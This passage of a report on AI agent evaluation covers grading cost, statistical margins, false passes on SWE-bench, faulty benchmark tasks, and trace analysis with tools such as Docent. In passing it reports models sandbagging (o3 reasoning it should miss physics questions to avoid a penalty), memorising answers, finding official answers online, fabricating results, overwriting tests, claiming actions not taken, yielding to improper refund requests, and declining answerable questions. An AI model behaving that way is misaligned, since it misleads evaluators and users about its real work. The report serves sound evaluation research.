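At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the 240 hours of rating would cost $7,200 per model. After four models, the ratings would have cost more than the roughly $23,000 paid for the freelancers' samples. A tester who budgets only for collecting tasks will badly underestimate the cost of keeping a human-marked benchmark going.

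Automatic checks shift much of this effort to building the evaluation. If an engineer needs 12 hours to write a check that saves one hour of rating per attempt, the check recovers that time after 12 attempts. Sun and colleagues tested around 30 combinations of model and harness, more than enough to justify writing such a check. A company choosing between two models once would do better to have someone read the results.

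Once checking is nearly free, running the models becomes the main expense. A frontier agent costs $3 to $10 per task on Agents' Last Exam, so attempting all 152 public tasks once costs about $460 to $1,500. Sun and colleagues divide the tasks into three difficulty tiers so testers can run only what they can afford.

Programs can also save raters time without replacing them. In the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of AI deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files. If a program rejected those deliverables before anyone looked at them, the raters would save about 42 of the 240 hours. The program would need to be written carefully, because a file that one viewer can't open may work in another.

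### How many tasks, and how many attempts?

Expensive checking tempts testers to use few tasks. For tasks that each count as a pass or a fail, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, it is about 15 points with 11 tasks and about 3 points with 240. The usual 95% interval is roughly twice as wide in each direction. A model that scores 50% on 11 tasks could therefore have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and four times as much checking.

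Running the same tasks again reduces the margin of error less than adding new ones. In APEX-Agents, each agent tried each of the 480 tasks eight times. The leading agent's score of 24.0% would have a margin of about 1.4 points if all 3,840 attempts were independent, and about 3.8 points with a single attempt at each task. Vidgen and colleagues report a margin of 3.3 points, so the seven extra attempts narrowed it only slightly. Repeated attempts give a more precise measure of how the agent does on those 480 tasks, but the choice of tasks remains the larger source of uncertainty.

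Comparisons between models can be more precise because both models try the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails, since the rest don't help to separate them. Vidgen and colleagues used such a test and found no significant difference between the top two agents, which were one point apart.

Testers still need repeated attempts to measure pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task i, and T the number of tasks. Then

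pass@1 = (1/T) Σ pᵢ

pass^k = (1/T) Σ pᵢᵏ

If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and the attempts are independent, a user who needs eight good results in a row would get them about 43% of the time (pass^8 = 0.9⁸).

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which affects how many of them an agent can do consistently. If every task in APEX-Agents were equally hard, an agent with a pass@1 of 24.0% would succeed eight times running on about one task in 90,000. The leading agent did so on 13.4% of the tasks. It never succeeded on 63.3% of them, and on the remaining 23.3% it passed a little under half of its attempts. The average score therefore doesn't show that the agent does some tasks dependably and can't do a much larger group at all. A sales department would learn more about which group its own report belongs to by having the agent attempt it eight times than by looking at the benchmark's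 average.

Vidgen and colleagues also report pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which was 36.7% for the same agent. Whether a user can benefit from that higher figure depends on how much work it takes to check the attempts. A user with a reliable automatic check can run the agent eight times and keep an attempt that passes. Otherwise, somebody has to read up to eight reports to find a good one, and may do better to write the report from scratch.

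## How often does a passing result fall short of usable work?

A user who runs an agent eight times and keeps an attempt that passes relies on the check being right. In SWE-bench Verified, whose tests are the best-studied check, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. Auditors of the benchmark also found tests that reject correct work. Passing unusable work raises a score and rejecting correct work lowers it, so a score can look plausible even when both errors are common.

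### What grader errors do to a score

Recall the formula from the sales test, where p is the true share of acceptable work, a the false pass rate and b the false fail rate:

measured pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model's work is acceptable 40% of the time, and the grader rejects 10% of acceptable work and passes 30% of unacceptable work. The model gets 36 points from acceptable work and 18 from unacceptable work, for a score of 54%. A second model whose work is acceptable 50% of the time scores 60% with the same grader, so the measured gap is 6 points when the true gap is 10.

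When the grader's error rates, a and b, are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b), which is 0.6 here. A smaller gap is harder to tell from noise, so separating these two models would take about 2.8 times as many tasks as it would with a perfect grader.

The formula gives the share of passes that are bad, which is (1 − p)a divided by the measured pass rate. This share is 18 out of 54, or one in three, for the first model and one in four for the rival. A weak model whose work is acceptable only 10% of the time would score 36%, but three in four of its passes would be bad. A pass from a weaker model is therefore weaker evidence of good work.

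A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards from the score:

p = (measured pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the first model, (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60 gives 40% again. But someone has to estimate the error rates by checking real deliverables, and the rates may differ between models.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR has compared automatic tests with human review twice. In the first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR ran the original developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, on the agent's code. It then reviewed 15 attempts by hand to see whether a project could merge them into its main code without substantial extra work.

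The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of 19 points either way. None of the 15 reviewed attempts was ready to merge, but only four of them had passed the tests. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the average time to do an issue from scratch. The passing attempts may therefore still have saved some work, but the estimate doesn't include the time to find the faults.

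Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate. If half of all passing changes were ready to merge, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. The two projects are also unusually strict, as METR acknowledges, and the agent was basic.

In the second, much larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

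The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them which ones came from AI. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them not to reject a change for lacking new tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68. In terms of the formula, this treats the maintainers as a grader with a 32% false fail rate and no false passes.

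The models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this correction, and 35 points lower without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on nearly 60% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or about a third after the correction.

The 68% is based on 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR left out of its intervals. If the true figure were 55%, the corrected gap would fall to about 16 points, which is still large. The gap also appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

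Maintainers rejected some changes for code quality, such as wordy code or departures from the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. The maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to rise more slowly over time than the test scores, but that result was weak and no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best at the time of their release.

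These models are all now more than a year old, and each had one attempt with no feedback, while human developers normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study therefore shows how far test scores overstated the amount of finished work in 2024 and 2025, and the gap could be smaller for current models.

### When the tests reject good work

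OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and signs that models had memorised answers.

To find faulty tests, OpenAI ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

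- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular implementation. One task asks for a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that calls it something else fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work the task didn't ask for. One came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function. The task describes one bug, but the tests check all three.
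- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But those 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for honest improvement.

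Some models could pass the faulty tests because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task never clearly asks for. The model's written reasoning mentions that the web framework Django added such a setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had seen the original fixes, so a second AI model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some of the fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. These examples show that all three had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many.

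Memorisation makes the faulty tests more harmful. If every model failed the 82 tasks, their scores would be too low but still comparable. However, a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` avoids being wrongly failed, so it scores higher than an equally skilled model that doesn't remember it.

These faults also affect METR's second study, in which METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR did have them review some failing changes, and found an acceptable one for only one of 27 issues. But it had not chosen those changes at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that good work fails more often on the hard tasks. Suppose every model had solved all of the faulty 16% and the maintainers had accepted half of those solutions. That would add 8 points to the maintainer scores, or about 12 after dividing by 0.68, and reduce the average gap from 24 points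 to about 12.

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

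Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too weak and let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the AI-assisted review put the figure at only 4.1%, so the agents seem to have been worse at noticing missing checks than at noticing unfair ones.

The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of its tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and memorised or lucky answers could explain the rest.

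### Tasks that an idle agent can pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such problems across many kinds of agent test. They distinguish two conditions a good test must meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

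In the sales example, accidentally leaving a copy of the analyst's workbook in the folder would undermine task validity, because an agent could copy the right totals without being able to calculate them. If the grader checked only the national total, the evaluation would lack outcome validity, because a report with every regional total wrong would pass as long as the errors cancelled out.

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, adding a third part on what benchmark makers should report. They drew the checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier studies of faults and their own experience, then applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They then ran experiments to measure how much individual faults mattered.

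| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | In 38% of tasks, the correct outcome is to change nothing | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance coding | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the work |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The test data varies in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
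| WebArena, tasks on websites | The grader ignores irrelevant text around an answer and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, computer use | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on the browser tasks |

The τ-bench result is the most embarrassing because the idle agent beat a working one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The benchmark included impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, to test whether an agent would refuse. But the grader compared the booking records before and after, which are the same whether an agent explained the fare rules or did nothing. This fault violates both conditions, and the checklist has items for each that would have caught it.

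The table contains worst cases, some of which require an agent to exploit the fault deliberately. The SWE-Lancer problem doesn't mean that any published score came from overwritten tests. The OSWorld and KernelBench faults, however, affect agents that are trying to do the work properly.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader only looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word in its request, even where the database would never run it. This had raised scores by 32.5 points. The team found a second fault because agents kept passing another attack in trial runs. The agents had direct access to a server that they should have been able to reach only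 through a successful attack.

### Errors in exact answers

In mathematics, a program can check a numerical answer against the correct one. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, so nobody has to judge an explanation or writing style.

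In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. After people reviewed the problems, the revised version of June 12 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors were about as common in the main set (128 of 300) as in the hardest group (19 of 50).

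The 42% may include errors less serious than the "fatal" ones in the May notice. But if a third of the stored answers had been wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 67%, and the highest scores would have measured how often a model's answers matched the problem writers' mistakes.

This suggests that a task's difficulty matters as well as the type of check. People notice an error in an easy problem quickly because many of them can solve it. When a problem takes an expert several days, a wrong reference answer can go unnoticed for a long time, and testers will naturally blame the model when its answer differs. Reviewing every problem became practical only with stronger models.

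Epoch AI has since started auditing other organisations' tests. It launched Benchmark Reviews in early October 2026, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the aim as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Each benchmark is rated Verified, Flawed or not enough information. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, announced one new Verified result, three Flawed and four with not enough information. The last rating is still useful to buyers, who should be as careful with a score that can't be checked as with a faulty one.

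SWE-bench Verified is among the tests marked Flawed, but the text of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors. OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%. Epoch AI justified its lower estimate partly by noting that the issues came from fixes that maintainers had merged. But a merged fix only proves that one good solution exists, and the tests may still reject every other solution.

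### How much should the gaps count?

A developer could fairly complain that METR's maintainers applied standards that weren't in the task descriptions. In SWE-bench, the agent gets a bug report, which usually doesn't mention naming conventions or how to write comments. Requiring an unstated style might seem as unfair as writing tests that require an unstated function name.

In its July audit, OpenAI treated a requirement as reasonable if a model could work it out from nearby code and the project's conventions, and as a fault if it could not. By that standard, an agent can be expected to match the style of the file it is editing, but not to guess the name `get_annotation`.

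Whether style should count also depends on the claim being made. Someone who wants to show that an agent can fix bugs need only count the changes that failed to work or broke other code, and the false pass rate will be lower than METR's headline figure. An estimate of how much work an agent saves a maintainer has to include style, though perhaps with less weight, because style problems are often quick to correct. Standards may also change as AI writes and reviews more of the code.

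Human judgement is the other weak point, because the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. Dividing by 0.68 corrects for this only if maintainers are as strict with good AI work as with good human work. Some of them may have recognised the human changes, which were already part of the projects. That would have raised the acceptance rate for human work and made the gap look too big.

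METR therefore tried a more forgiving measure, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this threshold, and the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments stayed much the same. OpenAI's engineers also sometimes disagreed with the AI-assisted review about what was wrong with particular tasks, matching it in 74% of cases. But "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. So people disagree more about the details than about whether there is a problem.

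For anyone choosing between models, the most important reply is that errors in the scores don't necessarily change how models rank. Under the formula, this holds if the error rates are the same for every model and add up to less than 100%. METR says its results don't rule out using benchmarks to compare models, but its data give some reason for doubt. For each model, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

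| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so more of its passing changes were unacceptable to maintainers. These times are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. The middle of the table could easily change with more data. GPT-5's drop is an example of false pass rates differing between models, which makes rankings unreliable.

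Incorrect passes can also distort leaderboards. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found incorrect changes passing the tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Models near the top are often only a point or two apart, so a few faulty tasks can reorder them. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that such faults can promote weaker models and penalise better ones. A two-point lead therefore means little until someone has audited the tasks, though a 20-point lead will probably survive these errors.

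### Testing the grader before the models

Many of these faults would have come to light if the makers had run the grader on work whose quality they already knew. This takes a few hours for most automatic graders and needs no AI model. Each kind of trial submission catches something different:

- The reference solution should pass. If it fails, the task or its environment is broken. Zhu and colleagues recommend a program that solves each task automatically to show this.
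- A different correct solution should pass too, ideally from someone who hasn't seen the tests. The reference solution for the diagram tool passes its own tests because it contains `get_annotation`, so only an independent solution would have exposed the fault.
- An empty submission should fail. This would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately. Where refusing is the right response, the grader could also check that the agent gave the customer the correct reason.
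- A submission that lists every possible answer should fail. On τ-bench, an agent could dump the whole database into its reply and pass some tasks that way. Together with the impossible tasks, this overstated performance by 40 points.
- Deliberately wrong work should fail, including work that is nearly right. For the sales report, that could be a workbook that counts returned goods twice, or one that leaves the large order in the wrong quarter.

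Programming contests have a well-developed version of the last check. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* quotes the makers of a coding benchmark on how the contest site Codeforces does it. Expert testers invent unusual and extreme inputs until the tests catch every flawed solution they can think of, and other users can then submit their own inputs to break solutions that passed. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott applied the same idea to AI graders by testing them on economics papers with known errors.

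If a tester submits 50 deliberately wrong deliverables and all of them fail, the false pass rate for errors of that kind is probably below 6%. But the models may make errors that nobody thought to plant, so the tester also needs to look at their real output.

To estimate how much of the work is usable, somebody has to read a sample of the failures as well as the passes. Suppose the grader passes 28 of the 40 sales reports. A manager reads all 40 and finds that seven of the passes are unacceptable and two of the 12 failures are fine. The true rate is then 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, instead of 70%. The grader passed 7 of the 17 unacceptable reports, a false pass rate of 41%, and failed 2 of the 23 acceptable ones, a false fail rate of 9%. If the manager had read only the passes, she would have missed the two good reports among the failures. In a bigger test, it would be enough to read random samples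 of passes and failures, as long as each model's work is sampled separately.

Agents must also be unable to reach the tests or the answers. The simplest way is to keep the tests outside the agent's environment and copy them in after it has finished. METR had to throw out several runs in its first study because the agent found the human fix on GitHub. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes all project history after the issue. It also tells the model not to modify the tests, since a sensible change such as renaming a function could otherwise count as a failure.

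AI can now do much of the search for faulty tasks, as it did for FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, but people still have to confirm what it finds. The deeper reviews confirmed faults in 70% to 87% of the 286 tasks that OpenAI's first filter flagged. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so the audit gives little evidence of how many faults the filter missed.

Makers can then correct or remove the faulty tasks, but users also need to know which ones they were. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail showing what reviewers checked and removed, which hidden requirements the tests assume, and what the makers did to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, models should get a second score on that part. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise results on their own private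 tests. OpenAI published the findings of its two SWE-bench audits but didn't list the faulty tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate the old scores excluding those tasks.

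## What should a trace record, and how does it explain a score?

Auditing a benchmark's tasks and grader can show how often its verdicts are wrong, but not why a model passed or failed a particular task. Finding that out requires looking at the trace of the run, which researchers also call a log or transcript.

### One failure, several explanations

Suppose an AI system writes the quarterly sales report and fails because the northern total is wrong. It may have subtracted the returned goods twice, which would show a lack of skill. But the same failure could have other causes:

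- The spreadsheet tool crashed on the full order export, so the model worked from a preview of the first thousand lines.
- The time limit ran out before the model reached the last month's orders.
- The model refused to open a file because it contained customers' names.
- The instruction didn't say whether a newly acquired branch belonged to the northern region.
- The total was correct, but the grader read the wrong cell.

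The score is zero in every case. The director should avoid a model that can't handle returns, but the tester could fix most of the other problems in an afternoon.

A pass is ambiguous too. The model may have done the analysis well, remembered a published copy of the report, found the answers instead of working them out, or made two mistakes that cancelled out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of public traces and compared their findings with reports from METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers. They list real cases of most of these problems. In some tests, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failures. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's tests, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models refused a task or stopped working without explanation, and graders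 counted both as ordinary failures. In one trace, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose because doing too well would bring a penalty.

Failures also differ in how much harm they would do in real use. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the project both score zero.

### What a usable trace holds

A trace should cover everything the agent received, everything it did, and how the grader judged the result. For the sales test, that means keeping the following:

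| Record | What it could settle |
| --- | --- |
| The exact model version, its settings and the date | Whether two runs with different scores used the same model |
| The version of the harness, with its tools and limits | Whether the model was able to recalculate a workbook |
| Every instruction, including those from the harness and the model's developer | Whether the model had conflicting orders |
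| Each tool call, with the full reply or error message | Whether the order export opened |
| Requests that the mail server and other services received | Whether the memo went to the director, or to anyone else |
| The files before and after the run | Whether the model altered the original orders |
| Time, tokens and price | Whether the model ran out of time, and what a report costs |
| The grader's input, rubric, verdict and reasons | Whether a correct total failed |

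Recording a model's name may not be enough to identify the version tested. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice. Services that resell access to many models may also supply a compressed version under the original name. Testers can't prevent this, but they can more easily explain a sudden change in scores if they have saved the date and any version details that came with the replies.

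A model's settings can affect its score as much as its version. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office workflows and other tasks, and varied how much reasoning two models could do. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 32% of the workflow tasks on all three attempts with a low reasoning budget and 56% with a high one. GPT-5.4 rose only from 58% to 60%.

Conflicting instructions are easy to miss because they can come from different places. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, the task instructions required agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, but the harness instructions required them to return an answer and mark it "false". Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer. This counted as a wrong answer, and anyone who read only the task instructions would have blamed the model for it.

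Testers should record costs in tokens as well as dollars, because prices change. OpenAI's o3, for instance, has become 80% cheaper since its release. But token counts alone can mislead a buyer. In Claw-Eval, DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per attempt as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost $0.07, compared with $0.63 for Opus. Recorded times can mislead too. Kapoor and colleagues ran so many agents in parallel that providers' rate limits may have slowed some of them, which wouldn't happen to an ordinary user.

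### From traces to causes

Reading traces at random mostly produces anecdotes. A more orderly analysis has five steps:

1. Read a sample of runs, including passes. Tasks that hardly any model passes, or that strong models fail more often than weak ones, are good places to start because the task itself may be faulty.
2. Label the failures, and turn each label into a precise rule. "The model was careless" might become "the model reported a total without opening the order export".
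3. Have an AI model apply the rules to the remaining traces.
4. Have people label some traces that nobody used in writing the rules, and compare their labels with the model's.
5. Change the suspected cause, leave everything else alone, and run the test again.

Ye and colleagues took the first three steps with Claw-Eval's workflow tasks. They read 100 failed attempts, discussed them until they agreed on eight kinds of failure, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort 648 cases where a model failed a task on all three attempts.

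| Kind of failure | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Acted on an assumption without reading the data supplied | 21.9% |
| Used the right tool with a wrong value, such as the wrong recipient | 17.6% |
| Followed the right procedure but produced poor content | 17.6% |
| Misunderstood the instruction | 15.6% |
| Stopped before finishing the required steps | 14.2% |
| Never recovered from a tool error | 8.2% |
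| Reported an action that it had not taken | 2.5% |
| Chose a tool that could not do the job | 2.5% |

A developer could conclude from this that choosing tools is no longer the main difficulty. But Ye and colleagues report no human check of Gemini's labels, and all eight labels attribute failure to the agent, so Gemini could not mark a task or grader as being at fault. On one task about clashing calendar entries, none of the 14 models passed any attempt, so somebody should probably check that task before concluding that all 14 lacked the skill.

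Comparing the model's flags with people's labels gives its recall, the share it flags of the runs that have a behaviour, and its precision, the share of flagged runs that have the behaviour.

Suppose a model searches 400 failed runs of a sales-report task for cases where the agent never opened the order export. It flags 50, and a person confirms 40 of them, so precision is 80%. The person then reads 70 of the 350 unflagged runs and finds two more cases, which suggests about ten in all 350. The model therefore found 40 of about 50 actual cases, so recall is about 80%. Reading only the flagged runs would not have revealed the missed cases.

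Which figure matters more depends on the purpose. When testers are looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues advise them to worry mainly about misses, because people can dismiss the few false alarms by hand. To support a claim about how a behaviour affects the score, testers need both figures to be good.

The last step tests an explanation. *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* gives an example from InterCode, a common benchmark for assessing cyber risk. The traces showed GPT-4o trying to use software packages that were missing from its environment. Adding those packages raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%, with no change to the model.

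After a repair, the tester should rerun the whole test, not just the failures. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing each of 40 sales report tasks, and it passes 28. If the tester repairs the spreadsheet tool and reruns only the 12 failures, about eight will pass even if the repair made no difference.

Experiments can also test explanations of a model's motives. *Why do models task game* examines why models sometimes satisfy a grader without doing what the user wanted. DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. A trace might have suggested this, but establishing it required changing those beliefs.

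### Docent and Inspect Scout

Testers can search traces with Docent, a tool made by the research organisation Transluce, instead of building the search step themselves. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to find broken tasks, harness faults and unexpected behaviour within minutes. According to Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, the user uploads traces or connects Docent to the program that calls the model, then asks a question such as "why did it fail?" Docent reads the data, prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous, and writes a rubric for an AI judge to apply. People can label some of the traces to improve the judge. Docent handles only text, so it would be little help with an agent that edits video.

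Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) announced a public alpha of Docent in June, along with a framework meant to make such analyses verifiable. Verifiability seems a sensible priority, since a reader who distrusts a benchmark score has no obvious reason to trust an AI's summary of the traces.

Inspect Scout is an open-source alternative that Meridian Labs built with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its users write scanners, small programs that each look for one thing in every trace. A scanner can search for fixed text, such as an error message, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It can also use an AI model to recognise something that takes many forms, such as a refusal. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists support for traces from several sources, including Claude Code, and for comparing a scanner's results with human labels.

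CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it infeasible to check every trace for cheating by hand, so it built a system of AI reviewers to help. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes a loop in which testers design a scanner, check its results and revise it.

### What 21,730 runs showed

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the largest published example of this kind of analysis among the studies here. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on tests of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. They kept all the traces, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. At ten minutes a run, one person would need about 3,600 hours, or nearly two working years, to read them.

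They used Docent instead. Most of their detailed figures come from 1,634 traces on three benchmarks: AssistantBench, SciCode (programming scientific algorithms) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the computations in research papers). In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The share of failures caused by these obstacles may be lower, because an agent can get past one and fail for another reason. Still, 40% is high enough to justify checking the traces before attributing failures to the model.

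On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in more than 60% of failed tasks. AssistantBench also told agents not to guess, and some followed this instruction too strictly. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer because it was uncertain whether the information was sufficient.

The traces also give reason to doubt some of the passes. In eight AssistantBench cases, agents found the official answers online, and in the other two benchmarks, some made up plausible results to satisfy the tests. Other agents made harmful mistakes, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card, that a score can't distinguish from harmless ones.

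The most expensive discovery was that one harness in τ-bench's official release gave agents worked examples taken from the airline test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

The researchers checked Docent's results by reading a sample of the traces it had flagged. This measures precision but not recall, so there may be more shortcuts and serious mistakes than they counted.

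In the same study, agents that checked their own work, for example by writing tests or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of this difference may arise because easy tasks leave agents more time for checking. Nobody reran the same agents with checking turned off, so we don't know whether making every agent check its work would help.

### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

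Kirgis and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, later re-examined the τ-bench airline tasks using traces from 13 models. They first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which stronger models did worse. AI judges then used each trace and the official answer to decide whether the attempt deserved to pass, without seeing the grader's verdict. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

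Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions, and in the other eight the database or the grading had errors. Without those 25 tasks, the models' average pass^5 (the chance of passing all five attempts at a task) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The score nearly doubled mostly because removing the faulty tasks, which had produced almost nothing but failures, halved the number of tasks and left the successes nearly unchanged. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to about 10.4 tasks passed reliably, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10. Removing the tasks is right if they really are faulty, but people who start their search among the failures will tend to find errors that lower scores. In their audit of the same benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found an error that raises scores,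 where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

The traces also revealed a difference between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A difference of that size would matter to an airline, though 13 tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

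### Claw-Eval grades from the record

Claw-Eval uses traces to produce the score, whereas testers usually consult them after scoring. Its 300 tasks, which have 2,159 criteria in total, consist of 161 workflow tasks with simulated services such as mail and calendars, 101 tasks with video, images or other visual material, and 38 conversations in which a simulated client holds back information until the agent asks. Of these, 250 are new and 50 are adapted from existing benchmarks.

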